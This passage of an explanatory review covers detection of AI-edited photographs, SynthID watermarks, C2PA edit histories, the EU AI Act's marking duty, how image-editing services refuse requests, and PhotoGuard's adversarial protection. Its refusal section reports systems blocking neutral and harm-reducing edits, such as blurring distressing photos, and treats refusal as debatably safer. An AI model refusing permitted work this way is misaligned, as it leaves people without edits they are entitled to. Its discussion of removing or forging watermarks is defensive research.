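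Latent diffusion compresses and re-expands the whole photograph, even if the edit changes only a nose. This discards some of the fine noise from the camera's sensor and leaves a faint trace across the entire picture. Nebioglu and colleagues attribute 97 per cent of the measured change in the background to compression and expansion alone.

The researchers confirmed the cause by changing one part of the process at a time. The detector Corvi2023 flagged 1 per cent of untouched photographs as fake, but 91 per cent of real photographs that had only been compressed and expanded. When they put the original content back into the edited area and kept the processed background, it still flagged 88 per cent. When they kept the invented content and restored the background, it flagged 11 per cent. Such a detector can flag a photograph whose content is unchanged and miss one with an invented object.

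B-Free seems to hold up best in the table, but its average depends on large edits. Its accuracy on restored edits was only 56 per cent when the edited area covered at most a fifth of the picture, as it did in 76 per cent of the collection.

Retraining helped, but the best network trained on restored edits reached only 75 per cent. Another, trained on both ordinary and restored edits, scored 69 per cent on restored edits from editing models included in its training data and 59 per cent on those from a model that was not. Ten times as much training data added only about 7.5 percentage points, so more data alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

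### Edits made from an instruction

Nguyen and colleagues found that existing detectors could hardly recognise edits made by Nano Banana. They tested the detectors on 1,950 Nano Banana edits and 1,950 real photographs, and none scored above 58 on AUC. Many of these detectors look for local signs of tampering, such as a seam around a pasted object. Editors such as Nano Banana leave no seam because they redraw the entire photograph.

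The researchers then retrained three of the detectors on 10,000 of Nano Banana's edits, and all three scored between 98 and 100. They did not score as well on other editors' edits. The first two columns of the table use the same 390 photographs and the same instructions, and the third uses edits from MagicBrush. All the figures are AUC scores.

| Retrained detector | Nano Banana | Qwen-Image-Edit | DALL·E 2 |
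| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruFor | 94.1 | 41.2 | 47.4 |
| MVSS-Net | 100.0 | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| PIM | 93.2 | 70.3 | 54.6 |

The detectors had mostly learned to recognise Nano Banana's output. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by putting the original content back into the edited area of its pictures. TruFor still distinguished these pictures from the originals with a score of 82.4, although the edit was gone. The score was 71.9 when the researchers instead placed only the edited area into the original photograph. MVSS-Net also recognised the undone edits more easily than the real ones.

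Nano Banana's pictures also carry an invisible watermark, and Nguyen and colleagues could not determine whether the detectors had learned to recognize the watermark or some other effect of redrawing. If it was the watermark, retraining had only produced a rough substitute for Google's own watermark detector.

A detector that explains its answer would be more useful to a fact-checker, but training it to explain can lower its score. Nguyen and colleagues trained an AI model to detect whether a picture had been edited and mark where, and it scored 93.1. When they trained it to write out its evidence before giving a verdict, the score fell to 53.1. It rose to 87.2 when they had the model give its verdict first and adjusted the training.

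The reason-first model's verdict depended on the region it cited as evidence, even when that region contained no edit. When the researchers erased the cited region in an edited picture, the verdict changed 77 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a random region of the same shape. The gap was almost as large for real photographs that the model had wrongly called edited.

### Several edits in a row

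People often edit a picture more than once, and each edit can cover the traces of the one before. To study this, Hoi, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 91,526 portraits in *SEED*. Diffusion models made one to four changes to each face, such as colouring the lips and then adding a hat. A detector has to name all the changes in the order they were made.

Hoi and colleagues' own detector, FAITH, combines ordinary features of the picture with its finest details, which they extract with a mathematical tool called a wavelet transform. The table uses the strictest measure that Zhu and Zheng (2025) defined in an earlier version of *SEED*. Under this measure, an answer counts only if the entire sequence is correct.

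| Number of edits | Full sequence correct |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 2 | 77.1% |
| 3 | 50.4% |
| 4 | 24.5% |

If FAITH had a separate 93 per cent chance of identifying each edit, it would get all of a four-edit sequence right about 75 per cent of the time. The actual figure is a third of that, which fits the idea that later edits hide earlier ones. Many of the wrong answers were partly right, since FAITH identified 49 per cent of the individual steps in these sequences.

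The perfect score for unedited faces should be treated with caution because those faces had never gone through a diffusion model. The detector may have told them apart from edited faces by the same whole-image trace that Nebioglu and colleagues found.

Everyday damage to a picture, such as compression or noise, also made edits harder to trace. On average, FAITH recovered the full sequence of edits for 67 per cent of clean test pictures, 40 per cent after the strongest compression and 12 per cent with the most added noise. A program that always answered "no edits" would have scored higher than 12 per cent, because a fifth of the test portraits had no edits.

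### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is evidence added to a picture by the tool that made it. The most widely used example appears to be SynthID, from Google DeepMind. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of neural networks. The encoder changes a finished picture in ways people are not supposed to notice, and the decoder later checks for those changes without needing the unmarked picture. Since the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any generator.

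The watermark can also hold a short message, such as one identifying the model that made the picture. A longer message is harder to recover from a damaged file, and a stronger signal is easier to see, so designers have to balance message length, durability and picture quality. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the watermark is meant to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots.

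Gowal and colleagues compared a version of SynthID with other watermarks after setting each detector to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 1,000. They report that SynthID missed fewer marked pictures after common alterations and left fewer visible flaws. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, a popular service that checked a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, although a public detector can use a stricter setting.

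Google had marked more than 10 billion images and video frames with its SynthID watermark by October 2025. A year later the total was more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). The detector covers four companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia. It will also work with Apple's models "soon" (Romero, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, 2026).

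Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who posted them denied. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials don't prove that nobody had used AI on the pictures, because a politician may not know what a colleague's photo app did. But a false label on a genuine photograph could do as much damage as a missed fake, especially since people are likely to trust a watermark more than a detector's guess.

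A watermark usually gives limited information about what was changed in a partly edited photograph. Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports that Google's detector can point to the marked regions of a picture. This helps locate the edits if the rest is still the original photograph. If an editing program has redrawn and marked the whole picture, the detector can only show that the picture went through that program. The result would be the same for a holiday photograph with a lamp post removed and for a completely invented scene.

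A negative result is weaker evidence still. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the detector recognises only marks from Google and its partners, so a clean scan can't prove that a picture came from a camera. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible. People may try to remove a mark from a fake, or forge one on a genuine photograph to discredit it, and the designers aim to make both difficult and expensive.

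### Signed edit histories

A signed edit history can show in more detail what was done to a photograph. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. The history is metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the pixels.

A camera that supports the C2PA standard can create the first record when it takes the photograph. The record includes a hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents) and a digital signature that identifies the maker of the camera or software. If someone then crops the picture and adds a dog in programs that also support C2PA, each program adds a signed entry that refers to the previous version. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches, and changing the record invalidates the signature.

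A signed record can show that a real photograph came first and an AI tool changed it later, which a watermark normally doesn't show. But an entry may say only that someone used an AI tool, without describing what changed. The signature shows who vouched for the record, not whether the scene is genuine, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged event.

Gowal and colleagues note that the metadata holding this history often disappears by accident and that anyone can remove it deliberately. Many genuine photographs never had a C2PA record, so a missing one is not a sign of forgery. A watermark can hold a reference to a copy of the history stored elsewhere, so if a website strips the metadata, software can read the watermark and look up the record.

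### The EU's duty to mark altered pictures

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated and AI-altered images in a form that software can read. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also introduced the nudification ban, gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August.

The Act does not require a particular method, so companies can use watermarks, signed metadata or both. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the picture or its meaning. Brightening a photograph should therefore need no mark, but putting a different person in it should need one. Many requests are less clear. Removing a stranger from a beach photograph hardly changes its meaning, but removing someone from a photograph of a meeting could.

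Article 50 also requires those who use AI to create a deepfake to disclose it, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work. The Act exempts personal use, so a private user who makes a misleading picture may have no duty to label it, even though the company behind the tool has to mark it. The marking duty also can't do much about an editor that someone downloaded years ago and runs at home.

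### Refusing the request

A company that runs an editor on its own servers can refuse to make a picture. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested how four systems make that decision. Their collection, EditSafetyBench, has 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, in 11 categories, including violence, hate, sexual content and politics. They paired every image with the same nine instructions, which gives 5,940 cases.

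Three of the instructions are neutral, such as a request to improve the picture's quality. Three ask the system to blur or hide sensitive content, and three ask for something harmful. Using the same words with every image lets the researchers separate the effect of the picture from that of the text. The table gives the percentage of requests that each system blocked.

| Instruction | Image | Gemini | GPT Image | Qwen online |
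| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| Hide sensitive content | Safe | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Hide sensitive content | Unsafe | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 |
| Harmful | Safe | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 |

Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT Image blocked most harmful instructions, and the picture made almost no difference. They allowed more than three quarters of the neutral edits to unsafe pictures. Yang and colleagues conclude that these systems rely much more on the text than on the image.

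They also did not distinguish much between making an unsafe picture clearer and making it less harmful. GPT Image blocked 22.4 per cent of neutral requests for unsafe pictures and 20.5 per cent of requests to hide the sensitive part. Someone trying to blur a distressing photograph before sharing it would therefore have been refused nearly as often as someone trying to sharpen it.

Sexual content was the main exception. GPT Image allowed 60 per cent of all requests involving safe pictures in that category, but only 15 per cent of those involving unsafe ones. For hateful content, it allowed 66 per cent with safe pictures and 68 per cent with unsafe ones, so the picture apparently had no useful effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that software for recognising nudity is more mature. Whether a symbol or slogan is hateful depends more on context, which is harder to judge from pixels. The companies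 also differed in what they allowed, with GPT Image accepting 70 per cent of requests involving unsafe political pictures and Gemini 35 per cent.

The fourth system, a downloadable version of Qwen-Image-Edit that Yang and colleagues ran on their own computers, carried out every request. Refusal therefore mainly protects against people who use a company's service, though they may include most people without technical skills.

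Not all of the low figures for neutral edits are failures. Yang and colleagues count refusing to brighten a violent photograph as the safer choice, but they acknowledge this is debatable, since the picture already exists and a journalist may have good reason to edit it. They recorded only whether a system returned a picture, not whether the result was harmful. They also tested particular versions of the models with nine fixed instructions, and companies can change their filters at any time.

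More caution would also mean blocking more harmless requests. On 200 ordinary photographs, Gemini blocked 3.6 per cent of the harmless requests and GPT Image 0.7 per cent. On EditSafetyBench's safe pictures, whose subjects often resemble those of the unsafe ones, Gemini blocked about 11 per cent. A better filter would have to assess the picture and the request together. Even then, it usually couldn't determine whether the person in a photograph had agreed to the edit, and lack of consent was the central problem with many of Grok's pictures.

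### Protecting a photograph before posting it

All the defences so far depend on the company that made the editor or on somebody who checks the result. PhotoGuard was an attempt to give a photograph's owner some protection in advance. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented it in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023).

PhotoGuard looks for tiny changes to the pixels that mislead a latent diffusion model's encoder, the network that compresses the photograph into a grid of numbers. If x is the photograph, E is the encoder and z is the grid for some unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square, the program searches for the change δ that minimises

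‖E(x + δ) − z‖²

while no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount. A person still sees the same photograph, but the editor receives numbers that resemble those of a grey square, and the edit comes out looking unrealistic.

The search uses gradients much as StyleCLIP's latent optimisation does, and exploits the same sensitivity to tiny pixel changes that Liu, Gong and colleagues found in CLIP. Salman and colleagues built a stronger version that calculates its changes through the editing process as well as the encoder, which takes much more computing.

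In 2023, Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein found that ordinary image compression could undo much of the protection. Websites routinely compress uploaded pictures, so a photograph might lose its protection without anyone trying to remove it. In 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested similar tools that artists use to stop AI models from copying their style, and found that none protected artists reliably.

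One problem is that the owner has to choose the pixel changes before posting the photograph and can't update the copies that other people save. Someone who wants to edit the photograph can wait for a different model, and changes designed to mislead one encoder may have little effect on another. Salman and colleagues recognised this limit and proposed that the companies developing the models should provide the protection themselves and make sure that later models still respond to it.

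Even a lasting version would protect only photographs that somebody had treated before posting. It would not help people whose pictures are already online, or who appear in photographs that a school, employer or friend has published.
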